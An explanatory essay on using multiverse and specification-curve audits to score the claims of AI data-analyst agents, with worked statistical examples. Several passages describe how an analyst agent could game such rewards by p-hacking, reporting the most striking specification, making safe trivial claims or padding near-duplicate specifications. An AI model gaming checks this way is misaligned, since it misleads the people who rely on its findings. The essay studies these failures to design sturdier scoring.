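# Multiverse and specification-curve audits as a reward for AI data analysts

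## What a multiverse audit measures and how it could become a reward

In a multiverse analysis, a researcher answers one empirical question many times using the same data. The researcher lists the reasonable ways to clean the data, measure the variables and fit a statistical model, then runs every combination and reports all the results together. The method grew out of a worry in psychology and statistics that a published finding may depend on choices the researchers could just as well have made differently. A second party can also use it to audit someone else's claim, by running the alternatives and turning the spread of results into a number.

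AI agents now analyse data and write up findings with little supervision, and developers train agents by rewarding output that scores well. If striking results are rewarded, an agent can search many analyses and report the most striking one. It would gain less from that search if the reward depended on whether its claim held up across alternative analyses. In this proposal, the analyst is the AI agent that makes the claim and would receive the reward. The auditor is the person, program or agent that builds the alternative analyses and scores the claim.

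### One question, eight analyses

One question an analyst might ask is whether people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a large US health survey, measures vitamin D levels from blood samples and scores depression from 0 to 27 with a nine-item questionnaire, the PHQ-9.

The question leaves several decisions open. The analyst can apply survey weights, which correct for the survey's uneven sampling of the population, or leave them out. It can adjust for age and sex only, or also for income, education, body mass index and smoking. It can use the full depression score, or only whether the score reaches 10. Each decision is a fork, and a specification is a path from raw data to an estimate that takes one option at every fork. These three forks, with two options each, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. The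 multiverse is the set of specifications that the auditor judges defensible, together with their results. A specification is defensible if it answers the question asked, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) let two AI agents vary these choices, among others, on the survey's data. The results in the table, however, are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

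| | Survey weights | Adjustment | Outcome | Direction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | age and sex | full score | fewer symptoms | 0.001 |
| 2 | yes | age and sex | 10 or above | fewer symptoms | 0.01 |
| 3 | yes | full | full score | fewer symptoms | 0.03 |
| 4 | yes | full | 10 or above | fewer symptoms | 0.09 |
| 5 | no | age and sex | full score | fewer symptoms | 0.02 |
| 6 | no | age and sex | 10 or above | fewer symptoms | 0.12 |
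| 7 | no | full | full score | fewer symptoms | 0.40 |
| 8 | no | full | 10 or above | more symptoms | 0.75 |

The p-value in the last column is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if no association existed. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. An analyst could report only row 1 to claim an association, or only row 8 to claim there is none. P-hacking is reanalysing the data until a wanted result turns up and then reporting only that result. Paul Spector points out in *Multiverse Analysis Can Increase Research Integrity* that a multiverse analysis also reanalyses the data many times, but differs from p-hacking by reporting every result.

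P-hacking makes false positives more likely. If vitamin D had no association with depression and the eight analyses were independent, the chance that at least one came out significant would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three. The eight share the same respondents, so the true chance is lower, but it is still above the one in twenty for a single analysis. The problem can also arise without bad intent. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, describes an "invisible multiplicity" in which a researcher runs one analysis but would have run another had the data looked different. This inflates the error rate even though the researcher never tried the alternatives.

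Fa and Culjak gave their two agents opposite goals. One agent reported that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The other reported an estimate close to zero (p = 0.855). This is a toy demonstration with one agent per goal, and the prompts steered the first agent towards survey weights and full adjustment and the second towards neither. The results also conflict less than the p-values suggest. On the first agent's scale, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. Still, readers who saw only one write-up would draw different conclusions depending on which one they saw.

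### From the first multiverse to many human analysts

The term comes from Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalyzed two published studies on whether women's fertility during the menstrual cycle affected their religiosity and politics, and whether the effect differed between single women and those in relationships. The original team had processed its data in one way and found a significant result for religiosity in the first study (p = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues identified five choices in the data processing and, where they could, took the alternative options from the original team's earlier papers. That gave 180 combinations. They removed the inconsistent ones, and only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result. In the second study 88 of 210 did, and the result depended on how women who said they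 were dating or involved with one partner were classified. Most of the datasets that counted them as being in a relationship gave no significant effect.

One team's list of options may be too generous or too narrow. Many-analyst studies get their alternatives from people instead: independent teams receive the same data and the same question, and each does what it thinks best. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, recount the best-known case, in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. (Bertran and colleagues then put AI agents in the teams' place and found that a change of model or of instructions shifted the conclusions.)

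*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) covers a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, which addresses the possible objection that organisers of such projects pick questions on which experts are bound to disagree. The team took one claim from each study, gave the data to at least five analysts per claim and collected 504 reanalyses. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Agreement on the size of effects was much poorer. Among reanalyses with a usable effect size, only 34% were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. Conclusions from experiments held up more often than conclusions from observational data, and the analysts' self-rated expertise made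 no visible difference.

These figures may somewhat overstate how robust the literature is. The reanalysts could read the original paper, which may have anchored their choices, and the team had dropped studies whose published result it could not reproduce. With only five analysts, the true range of defensible answers for any single claim could also be wider. On the other hand, some of the disagreement may come from weak reanalyses. The sample still gives a reasonable base rate for these fields, in which most alternative analyses confirm an ordinary published claim but a sizeable minority do not.

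### Rewards, proxies and the missing verifier

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The reward is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, so an agent can get better at the proxy without getting better at the real task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on rewards assigned by an automatic checker, reviews earlier work showing that raising a proxy reward can lower the intended one and that stronger optimisation can widen the gap. To detect such a gap, researchers need a better measure alongside the proxy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one AI judge supplies the training reward, and three stronger judges from different developers,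 who must all agree, regrade the same answers as a check.

How much damage this does depends on how good the proxy is, and programming has a fairly good one. A program runs or crashes, and passes its tests or fails them, usually within seconds. A wrong program can pass a thin set of tests, but every failure eliminates a wrong program. Fa and Culjak argue that empirical science, and biomedicine in particular, has no counterpart to this. Eliminating a wrong claim about vitamin D takes an experiment, a control or an independent replication, and an agent that has only a dataset can run none of them. It can run more analyses, but each one that gives a publishable number looks like a passed test while ruling out almost nothing. They argue that iteration therefore shrinks the set of candidate programs in software but enlarges the set of plausible stories in data analysis.

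A developer who wants to train a data analyst anyway needs a substitute, such as a second AI model that grades the report. *VeriGraph* (2026) does this for open-ended research tasks. Its instructions tell the judge that no predefined correct answer exists and ask it to grade relevance, logical soundness and depth. A p-hacked report of row 1 could do well on all three. The judge also receives a summary of the agent's run, but this is limited to six messages of 280 characters each, which leaves little room for discarded analyses. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks learned judges below checks that execute code or measure something physical, because learned judges can be gamed.

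A multiverse audit is meant to provide a firmer test. Once the auditor has fixed the list of specifications, a computer runs them and counts how many show the claimed association, so the report's eloquence doesn't affect the count. This fits Fa and Culjak's recommendation that agents spend their effort looking for ways a claim could fail. But the audit doesn't replace an experiment. If depressed people spend less time outdoors, they get less of the sunlight their bodies need to make vitamin D. All eight specifications could then show an association between low vitamin D and depression even if vitamin D doesn't prevent depression.

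### The audit score

Let c be the claim, S the set of defensible specifications and w(s) the weight that the auditor gives to specification s. A general audit score is then a weighted share:

A(c) = Σ w(s) × 1[s supports c], summed over every s in S, with the weights adding up to 1.

The bracketed term equals 1 when the specification supports the claim and 0 when it does not. The score ranges from 0, when no specification supports the claim, to 1, when all of them do. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) already uses this type of score descriptively. In that study, AI agents rebuild the main estimate of each of 324 papers and count how many alternative specifications keep the paper's directional claim.

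In the invented table, the claim is that higher vitamin D goes with fewer symptoms. Each row has a weight of 1/8 and supports the claim if it has the right direction and p below 0.05. Rows 1, 2, 3 and 5 qualify, so A(c) = 4/8 = 0.50. This version of the score is the survival rate. The formula leaves three choices to the auditor, and each affects the score.

The score depends on what "supports" means. If an estimate only has to point in the right direction, seven rows qualify and the score rises to 0.875. This version is called sign consistency. The increase comes from rows 4, 6 and 7, which point in the right direction but are not significant. The survival rate treats them the same as row 8, which points in the wrong direction, even though an imprecise estimate is not evidence against a claim. The definition also matters in the human data, where Aczel and colleagues' 74% would become 98%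 if "supports" meant only "does not find the opposite". Steegen and colleagues suggested averaging the p-values, which requires no cut-off and gives about 0.18 for the table.

The survival rate also depends on how the specifications are weighted. An auditor who trusts the survey-weighted analyses three times as much as the others gives 3/16 to each of rows 1 to 4 and 1/16 to each of rows 5 to 8, and the survival rate becomes 10/16, or 0.625. Equal weights also reflect a judgement, that every specification deserves the same trust. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result in a multiverse for the one most likely to be true. The specifications may differ in how likely they are to be right, and they overlap heavily, so eight of them carry much less information than eight separate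 studies. An audit score of 0.50 therefore does not mean that the claim has an even chance of being true.

The choice of S affects the survival rate most in this example. An auditor might decide that "has a score of 10 or above" is a different quantity from "has a higher score" and drop the even-numbered rows. Three of the remaining four support the claim, so the survival rate is 0.75. A second auditor might decide that adjusting for age and sex alone is indefensible and keep only rows 3, 4, 7 and 8. One of those four supports the claim, so the survival rate is 0.25. Both auditors could give respectable reasons. Rohrer and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind, over digital technology and adolescent well-being. One team ran a large set of specifications on three datasets and concluded that any association was small. Critics ran a different set on the same datasets and found a substantial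 negative association between girls' social media use and their well-being.

*The Many Worlds of Analysis*, a textbook chapter on the method, describes two ideal ways to decide which specifications belong in S. Statistical software could log and publish every model the researcher ran, or a task force of rival experts could admit any specification that one of its members credibly defends. The chapter treats both as impractical for everyday research. The first is slightly more practical with an AI analyst, because its transcript can serve as the log, but that log would include only the specifications the analyst chose to try.

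### Reward, selection and pass mark

The same score can do three jobs, and errors in it matter more in some of them than in others.

Using A(c) as a training reward would shape what the analyst tends to write, but nobody appears to have published a training run that does this. According to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), an audit by AI agents takes hours of agent time and costs tens of dollars per paper, which would become expensive over the many thousands of attempts in a training run. The analyst also chooses c, and A(c) doesn't measure whether c is worth knowing. A weak claim such as "Vitamin D does not go with much worse depression" would probably survive all eight specifications. Unless the developer separately rewarded precise and informative claims, the analyst could learn to make safe ones.

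Instead of training the analyst, the auditor can keep whichever of several candidate reports has the highest audit score, A(c). Nothing carries over to the next task, so this puts less optimization pressure on the score than training does, but the pressure grows with the number of candidates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) measured this effect with verifiers of different strength. In its richer test domain, the true quality of the answer picked by a weak verifier peaked at 0.191 with 256 candidates and was 0.184 with 4,096, a difference within the noise. In a simpler domain, true quality fell as the number of candidates grew. With a strong verifier, it kept rising, from 0.056 to 0.357. Generating more reports would help only to the extent that the audit score tracks the truth.

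A pass mark is the least demanding use of the score, since a journal or a company would only need to know whether a claim clears some level before publishing or acting on it. But the number of claims that pass depends heavily on the level chosen. Of Aczel and colleagues' 100 claims, 80 would pass if more than half of the reanalysts had to agree with the original conclusion, 39 if more than 80% had to, and 34 if all of them had to. Aczel and colleagues caution against blanket rules for combining results across analyses, and Steegen and colleagues wrote that a multiverse analysis implies no threshold at which a finding counts as robust. Weighting can also change whether a claim passes. With equal weights, the vitamin D claim has a survival rate of exactly 0.50 and fails a mark of "more than half", but it passes with extra weight on the survey-weighted rows.

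## The specification curve and its joint test as a score

A survival rate of 0.50 is hard to interpret without knowing what rate a false claim would get on the same data. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) provides a way to find out. The researcher chooses the specifications, plots the results as a curve, and then compares the whole curve with curves from null data, in which the effect is known to be absent. An earlier working paper, *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), applies the method to a disputed claim about hurricanes.

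### Building the curve

A specification is defensible, and therefore included, if it tests the claim, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. For example, a researcher who wants the logarithm of a variable that is sometimes zero could use log(x + 1) or log(x + 1.1), but including both would count one choice twice. The researcher lists every combination of options across the analytic decisions, then deletes those that fail a condition.

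These conditions leave a lot to judgement. Simonsohn and colleagues write that "only an expert, not an algorithm" can identify the right set, and that different experts will arrive at different sets. This is awkward for an automated auditor, because the later steps take the set as given. They also regard control variables as a harder case than outlier rules, since adding a control often changes what the estimate means. (Stated causal assumptions give a firmer basis for choosing controls.)

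The hurricane claim comes from a 2014 study in which Jung and colleagues reported that hurricanes with more feminine names had killed more people. They suggested that people find such storms less threatening and take fewer precautions. The journal then published four critiques with alternative specifications in which the effect disappeared.

Simonsohn and colleagues identified five main decisions in the analysis. One was which storms to include. Jung's team had dropped the two deadliest, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416), after first running the analysis with them included. An analyst could also keep both, drop only Katrina, or drop storms that did extreme damage. Another decision was whether to measure a name's femininity with a rating from 1 to 11 or a male/female label. The rest concerned the regression model, the control variables, and whether a name should matter more in a more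 destructive storm. Combining the options gave 1,728 specifications.

The specification curve plots the estimates from smallest to largest. Under each point, a column of marks shows which options produced it, so a reader can see which choices go with high or low estimates. In the hurricane curve, the estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more deaths for a storm with a feminine name. All but 24 of the 1,728 estimates were in the claimed direction, and those 24 came from unusual combinations of choices, such as leaving out the year and using the logarithm of the damage. Only 37 of the 1,728 were significant. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that the journal could have published nearly 1,700 letters reporting a nonsignificant effect and 37 reporting a significant one.

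### Testing the whole curve

The hurricane claim therefore has a sign consistency of 0.99, which looks like strong support, and a survival rate of 0.02, which looks like none. To interpret either figure, the auditor needs to know what it would be if names had no effect on deaths. The specifications overlap too much to calculate this with a formula, so Simonsohn and colleagues simulate it.

They shuffle the column of names. Each storm keeps its deaths, damage, year and wind speed, but gets the name of a randomly chosen storm, so any remaining link between names and deaths is a coincidence. They run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, which gives one complete curve, and repeat this 500 times. They then reduce each curve to a single number, called the test statistic, and count how often the shuffled curves do at least as well as the real one:

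joint p = (null datasets with a statistic at least as extreme as the real one) / (all null datasets)

Of the 500 shuffled datasets, 425 had at least 37 significant specifications, so the joint p-value for this statistic is 425/500 = 0.85. By this measure, the real data look like data in which names don't matter.

Shuffling assumes that any storm could have received any name. This is only roughly true, because storms before 1979 all had names of one gender, as the supplement to Simonsohn and colleagues' 2020 paper notes. The same assumption about people, that anyone could have had any vitamin D level, is clearly false, because those levels vary with age, income and health. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues use the bootstrap, which builds new datasets by drawing rows at random from the original, with replacement. The auditor must first remove the effect, for example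 by subtracting the estimated effect of vitamin D from each person's outcome.

The 2020 version of the method has three test statistics: the median estimate, the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction, and a combined z. To calculate the combined z, the auditor converts each specification's p-value to a z-score and divides the sum of the z-scores by the square root of their number. This is Stouffer's method, which normally requires independent tests. The joint test avoids that requirement by comparing the result with the same calculation on null data, where the specifications overlap just as much.

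The 2015 version used the share of estimates with the same sign instead of the combined z. It also covered two findings from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs that carried randomly assigned names. The table gives the 2015 results for all three findings.

| Finding | Median estimate | Estimates with the claimed sign | Estimates also significant |
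|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 percentage points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

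The callback gap passes easily on two of the three statistics, and the hurricane claim fails on all three. The finding about CV quality passes or fails depending on the statistic, so a developer who turned the joint test into a reward would have to choose a statistic in advance.

The table also shows that sign consistency can be weak evidence. All 90 estimates of the callback gap had the claimed sign, yet the joint p-value for that result is 0.125. Simonsohn and colleagues give exact ties half weight, and no dataset can exceed 90 out of 90, so at least about a quarter of the shuffled datasets must also have had all 90 estimates on one side of zero. This happens mainly because the 90 specifications are so similar. They combine two regression models, three samples and fifteen definitions of CV quality, and the definition of CV quality should hardly affect the overall gap in callbacks.

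### What 15 significant results out of 24 are worth

An invented example shows the same problem with the survival rate. An auditor runs 24 specifications of a claim and finds that 15 are significant, all in the claimed direction, so the survival rate is 15/24, or 0.625. If there were no effect and each test had the usual 5% error rate, the auditor would expect 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 significant results. If the tests were also independent, the chance of getting 15 or more would be less than one in a trillion.

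The auditor then shuffles the data 500 times. In 30 of the shuffled datasets, 15 or more specifications are significant in the same direction. The joint p-value is 30/500 = 0.06, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

The two calculations differ so much because all 24 specifications use the same data. A chance pattern in the sample pushes most of the estimates in the same direction, so null datasets tend to have either no significant specifications or many. If the 24 specifications were copies of a single analysis, all 24 would be significant in 5% of null datasets. With a joint p-value of 0.06, the 15 significant results together provide about as much evidence as one borderline result.

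If each test really has a 5% error rate, the survival rate can be only so misleading, because it sets an upper limit on the joint p-value. Null datasets average 1.2 significant results, so at most 1.2/15, or 8%, of them can have 15 or more. A survival rate of 0.625 therefore implies a joint p-value between almost zero and 0.08. For the invented vitamin D table, where 4 of 8 specifications were significant, the upper limit is 0.4/4, or 0.10. The limit rises as the survival rate falls, so a lower survival rate narrows the range of possible joint p-values less.

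This limit disappears when the tests are faulty. In a simulation in the supplement, Simonsohn and colleagues applied Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to counts that violated its assumptions. The five specifications each used a different imperfect measure of the same variable, which had no effect. Each specification was still significant more than 40% of the time, so the average false claim would have more than 40% of its specifications significant even if the analyst hadn't searched for significant results. The joint tests had error rates at or slightly above 5%, because the faulty model also produced too many significant results in the null data.

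With 500 shuffles, a joint p-value of 0.06 has a margin of error of about 0.02, so a reward that jumped at 0.05 would sometimes depend on which shuffles were drawn. The auditor could use more shuffles, but 500 already means fitting 12,000 models for this example and 864,000 for the hurricanes. The treatment of ties can also matter. If 10 of the 30 shuffled datasets had exactly 15 significant specifications, giving them half weight would lower the p-value from 0.06 to 0.05.

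### The dispute over counting specifications

In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman (2026) describes giving one of her papers to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The paper compared how well people labelled images when they saw different presentations of a model's uncertainty. She asked the agent to reproduce the results and extend them with a multiverse, and deliberately gave it little advice. The agent varied the statistical model's structure and prior assumptions. At first it looked only at overall effects, although her hypotheses concerned specific conditions. It finished by reporting how often the results were significant.

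Hullman objects that this frequency has no clear meaning, because the specifications are chosen by an author and are "not draws from a probability distribution". If 15 of 24 are significant, that fraction depends on which options the author listed, and another author could have listed twice as many at one fork. Unless someone justifies a distribution over analyses, the fraction is not even the probability that a new analysis would support the claim.

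Rohrer and colleagues discuss an alternative reading they call possibilistic. If every specification in the set is justified, then every result is a possible answer, however rare. An auditor who followed this rule would judge a claim by its least favourable specification. This resembles Edward Leamer's extreme bounds analysis, an older method from economics in which a relationship counts as robust only if it is significant in every model. In the vitamin D table, row 8 alone would be enough to reject the claim. The rule avoids counting specifications, but it allows the worst one the auditor includes to defeat a claim by itself. Rohrer and colleagues call this reading typically unattractive, even when every specification is justified.

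The argument has practical consequences in political science. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, recount how Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications, counted how many results were significant and in which direction, and concluded that findings in the field were not robust. Katrin Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, some because they violated the assumptions of regression, and that the estimates became more stable once most of the unjustified ones were removed. In their rejoinder, Ganslmeier and Vlandas emphasised that the method shows which assumptions matter. Linde and colleagues think researchers should always read estimates together with the choices that produced them, and note that most scholars who have written about the question agree.

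Simonsohn and colleagues' method addresses part of this. The randomness in the joint test comes from the shuffling, which imitates the chance assignment of names to storms. The list of specifications stays fixed, so the test doesn't treat them as random draws. If the auditor lists twice as many options at one fork, the extra specifications appear in the null curves too. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that the list is subjective, but they argue that slanting a whole family of analyses without being noticed is harder than picking one convenient analysis. They also argue that the curve helps readers see whether two researchers disagree about which analyses are valid or have merely reported different ones.

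A textbook chapter, also called *Specification curve analysis*, shows that which specifications are significant can be more informative than how many are. It reanalyses a study of whether the ratio of two finger lengths predicts if someone was called a tomboy as a child. There are 24 specifications, from three ways of choosing the hand (right, left or average), two ways of scaling the ratio and four sets of controls. Eight are significant, and they are the eight that use the right hand. The curve therefore shows that significance depends on the hand, while scaling and controls make almost no difference. Someone who saw only the survival rate of 0.33 would miss this and might conclude that the result was generally fragile. The original researchers cited earlier work suggesting that the right hand best reflects testosterone in the womb. But they had measured both hands and had not registered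 a prediction in advance, so readers cannot tell whether they chose the right hand before seeing the results.

The reply answers the charge that the joint p-value rests on imaginary sampling, but it doesn't apply to the raw share, which has no null curve to compare with. Rohrer and colleagues also report doubts about whether the joint test's null hypothesis is sensible. The null data contain no effect in any specification, so a low p-value is evidence that at least one specification has an effect, not that all of them do or that the best one does. In the vitamin D example, the joint test could reject the null because of the four specifications that adjust only for age and sex, even if full adjustment would remove the association.

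### The three scores as rewards

Without a training run to go by, the effects of these scores on an analyst's behaviour are predictions from how the scores work.

An analyst rewarded for the raw share would learn to look for claims that are significant under most specifications. Some of these would be true and important, but in a very large dataset even a trivial association is significant under almost any analysis, so the analyst would learn to favor large datasets over evidence of large effects. It could also raise its score by adding near-copies of a significant specification or using tests with high false-positive rates. True effects in small samples would score poorly. If each specification has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, the expected share is 0.30, and the analyst would do better to avoid the question. Hullman expects widespread robustness checks to make papers "safer",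 and warns against confusing what people can stress-test with what is worth knowing.

The raw share handles honest claims of no effect badly. If support requires significance, such a claim scores zero. The auditor could count the non-significant specifications instead, which would give "feminine names make no difference" a score of 0.98. But almost any claim of no effect would score well in a small enough sample. Rohrer has used a specification curve to argue for no effect in a study of birth order and narrow personality traits such as risk-taking. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference. How much this proves depends on whether the study could have detected a difference large enough to matter, and the count of non-significant specifications doesn't show that.

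If the reward rose as the joint p-value fell, the analyst would gain much less from near-copies and faulty tests, because both would also affect the null curves. The joint test could also be better at detecting true effects in small samples. In the supplement's simulations, all three joint statistics detected a real effect more often than the individual specifications did, and the combined z did best. The simulated case was favourable, though, because the specifications used five different measures of the same variable, and combining them could average out some of the measurement error. Combining nearly identical specifications would average out much less.

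Claims of no effect remain a problem because, when there is no effect, a valid joint p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the auditor gave a higher reward for a higher p-value, an honest analyst's reward would depend on chance, and small samples would again help to hide real effects. The joint p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect or identify its cause. It doesn't correct for an analyst that tests many hypotheses and submits the one that looks most robust. For that problem, the blog Data Colada recommends testing new predictions from the same theory.

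Including the median estimate would make the score depend on effect size again, but rewarding a large median would encourage the analyst to choose small, noisy datasets, which often give large estimates by chance. It would be better to have the analyst state an estimate and reward it for being close to the median. An analyst that claimed 12 extra deaths from feminine hurricane names would then score lower than one that claimed 1.6.

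This version can also reward an honest claim of no effect. The analyst could claim that an effect is smaller than a stated amount, and the auditor could check whether the median and its margin of error both stay within that amount. A small sample would usually have too wide a margin to pass. To be fair to an analyst studying a true effect in such a sample, the reward would also have to give credit for a well-supported conclusion that the data are inconclusive. Otherwise, the analyst would learn to state an estimate with more confidence than the data allow.

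Taking a median requires estimates on a common scale. Simonsohn and colleagues had to convert each hurricane estimate into additional deaths, and the vitamin D specifications would need a similar conversion, since half use the full depression score and half use a cut-off. The median also depends on the mix of specifications, so adding near-copies of one specification can shift it. If most specifications share a flaw, such as ignoring time spent outdoors, the median will share it, and the analyst will learn to report a biased estimate.

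## Choosing the specifications from stated causal assumptions

The survival rate, the joint test and the median all take the list of specifications as given. A small penguin dataset shows how much their results depend on that list. In *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis*, Poldrack asks how bill length and bill depth vary together in 333 Antarctic penguins of three species. He ran 48 specifications, combining three ways of handling species with every combination of four other controls (sex, year, island and body mass). The model could leave species out, give each species its own baseline, or give each its own baseline and slope.

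Most of the specifications gave a significant positive relationship between bill length and depth. Some gave a significant negative one, and all of those left species out of the model. Penguins with longer bills have deeper bills within each species, but shallower bills when all the species are pooled, because the species differ in overall shape. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

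Sixteen of the 48 specifications leave species out, so up to a third of the multiverse can contradict the rest. If Poldrack had listed only one way of including species, the figure would be 16 out of 32, or half, with the same penguins. The two groups of specifications also suit different questions. A biologist studying how bill shape varies within a species should include species, while someone estimating a bill's depth from its length without knowing the species should leave it out. A score averaged over both groups is not a good measure for either purpose. Simonsohn and colleagues require every specification to test the claim, which would remove one group, but the auditor first has to decide what the claim means.

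### Confounders, mediators and colliders

The problem is harder when the claim is causal, because the right controls then depend on how the variables affect one another. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) explain this in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* with a fictional study of whether inflammation worsens depression. The researchers could adjust for variables such as age, pain and fatigue, each of which plays a different role.

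Age is a confounder because it affects both inflammation and depression. An analysis that omits it mixes the effect of age with the effect of inflammation. Pain is a mediator because inflammation causes pain, which worsens depression. Adjusting for pain removes the part of the effect that passes through it, which is correct for estimating the direct effect but not the total effect.

Fatigue is a collider, because inflammation and depression both cause it. Adjusting for a collider creates a non-causal association between its causes. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation must be tired for some other reason, and depression is a likely one. Low inflammation then appears to go with more depression.

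Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data for 300 people in which the direct effect of inflammation was 0.20 on a standardized scale. They built a multiverse mechanically, with 19 ways of measuring inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of controls and 4 rules for outliers. Of the 1,216 specifications, 27% were significant, some in the wrong direction, and the median estimate was 0.01. Noise in the blood markers would shrink the estimates, but not to zero. Much of the drop in the estimates came from adjusting for fatigue, which tended to make them negative. An auditor who used this multiverse would give a true claim a survival rate below 0.27.

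Analysts may disagree about whether fatigue is a collider, in which case adjusting for it is harmful. Fatigue might instead cause depression, which would make it a mediator, and an analyst who wants the direct effect would have to adjust for it. In this example, both accounts imply the same statistical relationships among the variables, so the data can't show which is correct.

### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain options

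Del Giudice and Gangestad propose that researchers classify each analytic decision before running any analyses. In a Type E decision, the options are equivalent, meaning that they measure the same thing about equally well and estimate the same effect with similar precision. All of them belong in one multiverse. In a Type N decision, there is good reason to think some options are better than others, and the worse ones should be left out of the multiverse. In a Type U decision, the options probably differ but nobody knows which is better, so the researcher should run a separate multiverse for each option and compare the results.

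This classification removed about 99% of the specifications in the inflammation example. Combining several blood markers is more accurate than using one, so most of the 19 measures were inferior and two remained. Removing outliers was better than keeping them, but the choice among three cut-offs was arbitrary. The model had to include age and pain and exclude the genetic measure. Only whether to include fatigue was uncertain, which left two multiverses of six specifications each, one with fatigue and one without.

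Real forks can be hard to classify. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to computational social science, where researchers often use machine learning to turn text into variables. One study it reanalyses examined whether German politicians from left-leaning parties publicly express more "communion", roughly a concern for other people. The original researchers had compared several algorithms for detecting communion and used only the one that best matched human coders.

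Linde and colleagues treated the choice of algorithm as a Type E decision. Treating it as Type N would have meant excluding every lower-scoring algorithm. They argued that an algorithm with better overall accuracy can still make errors that differ between parties, which would bias the final comparison. They also pointed out that published research had already used some of the lower-scoring methods. They admitted that others could object to this classification. The decision had a large effect on their multiverse of 960 specifications, because most of the other forks changed the estimates relatively little.

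Some of those specifications never produced an estimate, and one language model left more than half of the text unclassified. An audit score needs a rule for such cases. Counting a failed specification against the claim would penalize the analyst for a software problem. Dropping it could bias the score, because the unclassified text in this study was spread unevenly across the parties.

### Candidate graphs

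Del Giudice and Gangestad built their two multiverses by hand. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure that a computer can carry out once someone supplies the causal assumptions. Each set of assumptions is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Researchers who disagree about a control draw different arrows, and the auditor keeps each version as a candidate graph.

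A graph allows a specification if the specification's controls are valid under that graph. For the total effect of a treatment on an outcome, valid controls must meet two conditions. First, they can't include anything on a causal path from treatment to outcome, or anything affected by a variable on such a path. This excludes mediators and colliders such as fatigue that the outcome helps to cause. Second, they must block every other route by which treatment and outcome could become associated, including confounding. Software can check both conditions for every combination of controls, then run each specification once and sort the results by the graphs that allow them.

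The original score of 0.50 for the invented vitamin D table is wrong under either of two possible causal graphs. In the first, income, education, body mass index and smoking are confounders. Only the four fully adjusted specifications are then valid, and the survival rate is again 0.25. In the second, low vitamin D causes weight gain, which then worsens depression, and the other three controls don't matter. Body mass index is now a mediator, so only the four specifications that adjust for age and sex alone are valid. Three of those are significant, so the survival rate is 0.75.

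Okubo also measures how much of the spread in the estimates comes from disagreement about the world and how much from ordinary modelling choices. Let w(g) be the weight given to graph g, with the weights adding up to 1. Let m(g) and v(g) be the mean and variance of the estimates valid under that graph, and let m be the weighted mean across graphs. Then:

within-graph spread = Σ w(g) × v(g)

between-graph spread = Σ w(g) × (m(g) − m)²

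structural share = between-graph spread / (between-graph spread + within-graph spread)

Suppose the vitamin D estimates, on a common scale, average a 1.0-point reduction in symptoms under one graph and a 0.4-point reduction under the other, with a variance of 0.01 under each. With equal weights, the within-graph spread is 0.01, the between-graph spread is 0.09 and the structural share is 0.90. Settling this disagreement would take evidence about whether vitamin D affects weight, and running more specifications would do little to help. When the structural share is low, the finding is fragile under every graph if the spread is wide and robust under all of them if it is narrow.

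The structural share can mislead when the estimates within each graph are very close together, because small chance differences between the graphs then make up most of the spread. In a simulation where the disputed arrows made no difference to the result, the median share in a single dataset was still 49%. Okubo therefore recommends looking first at the gap between graphs and its margin of error.

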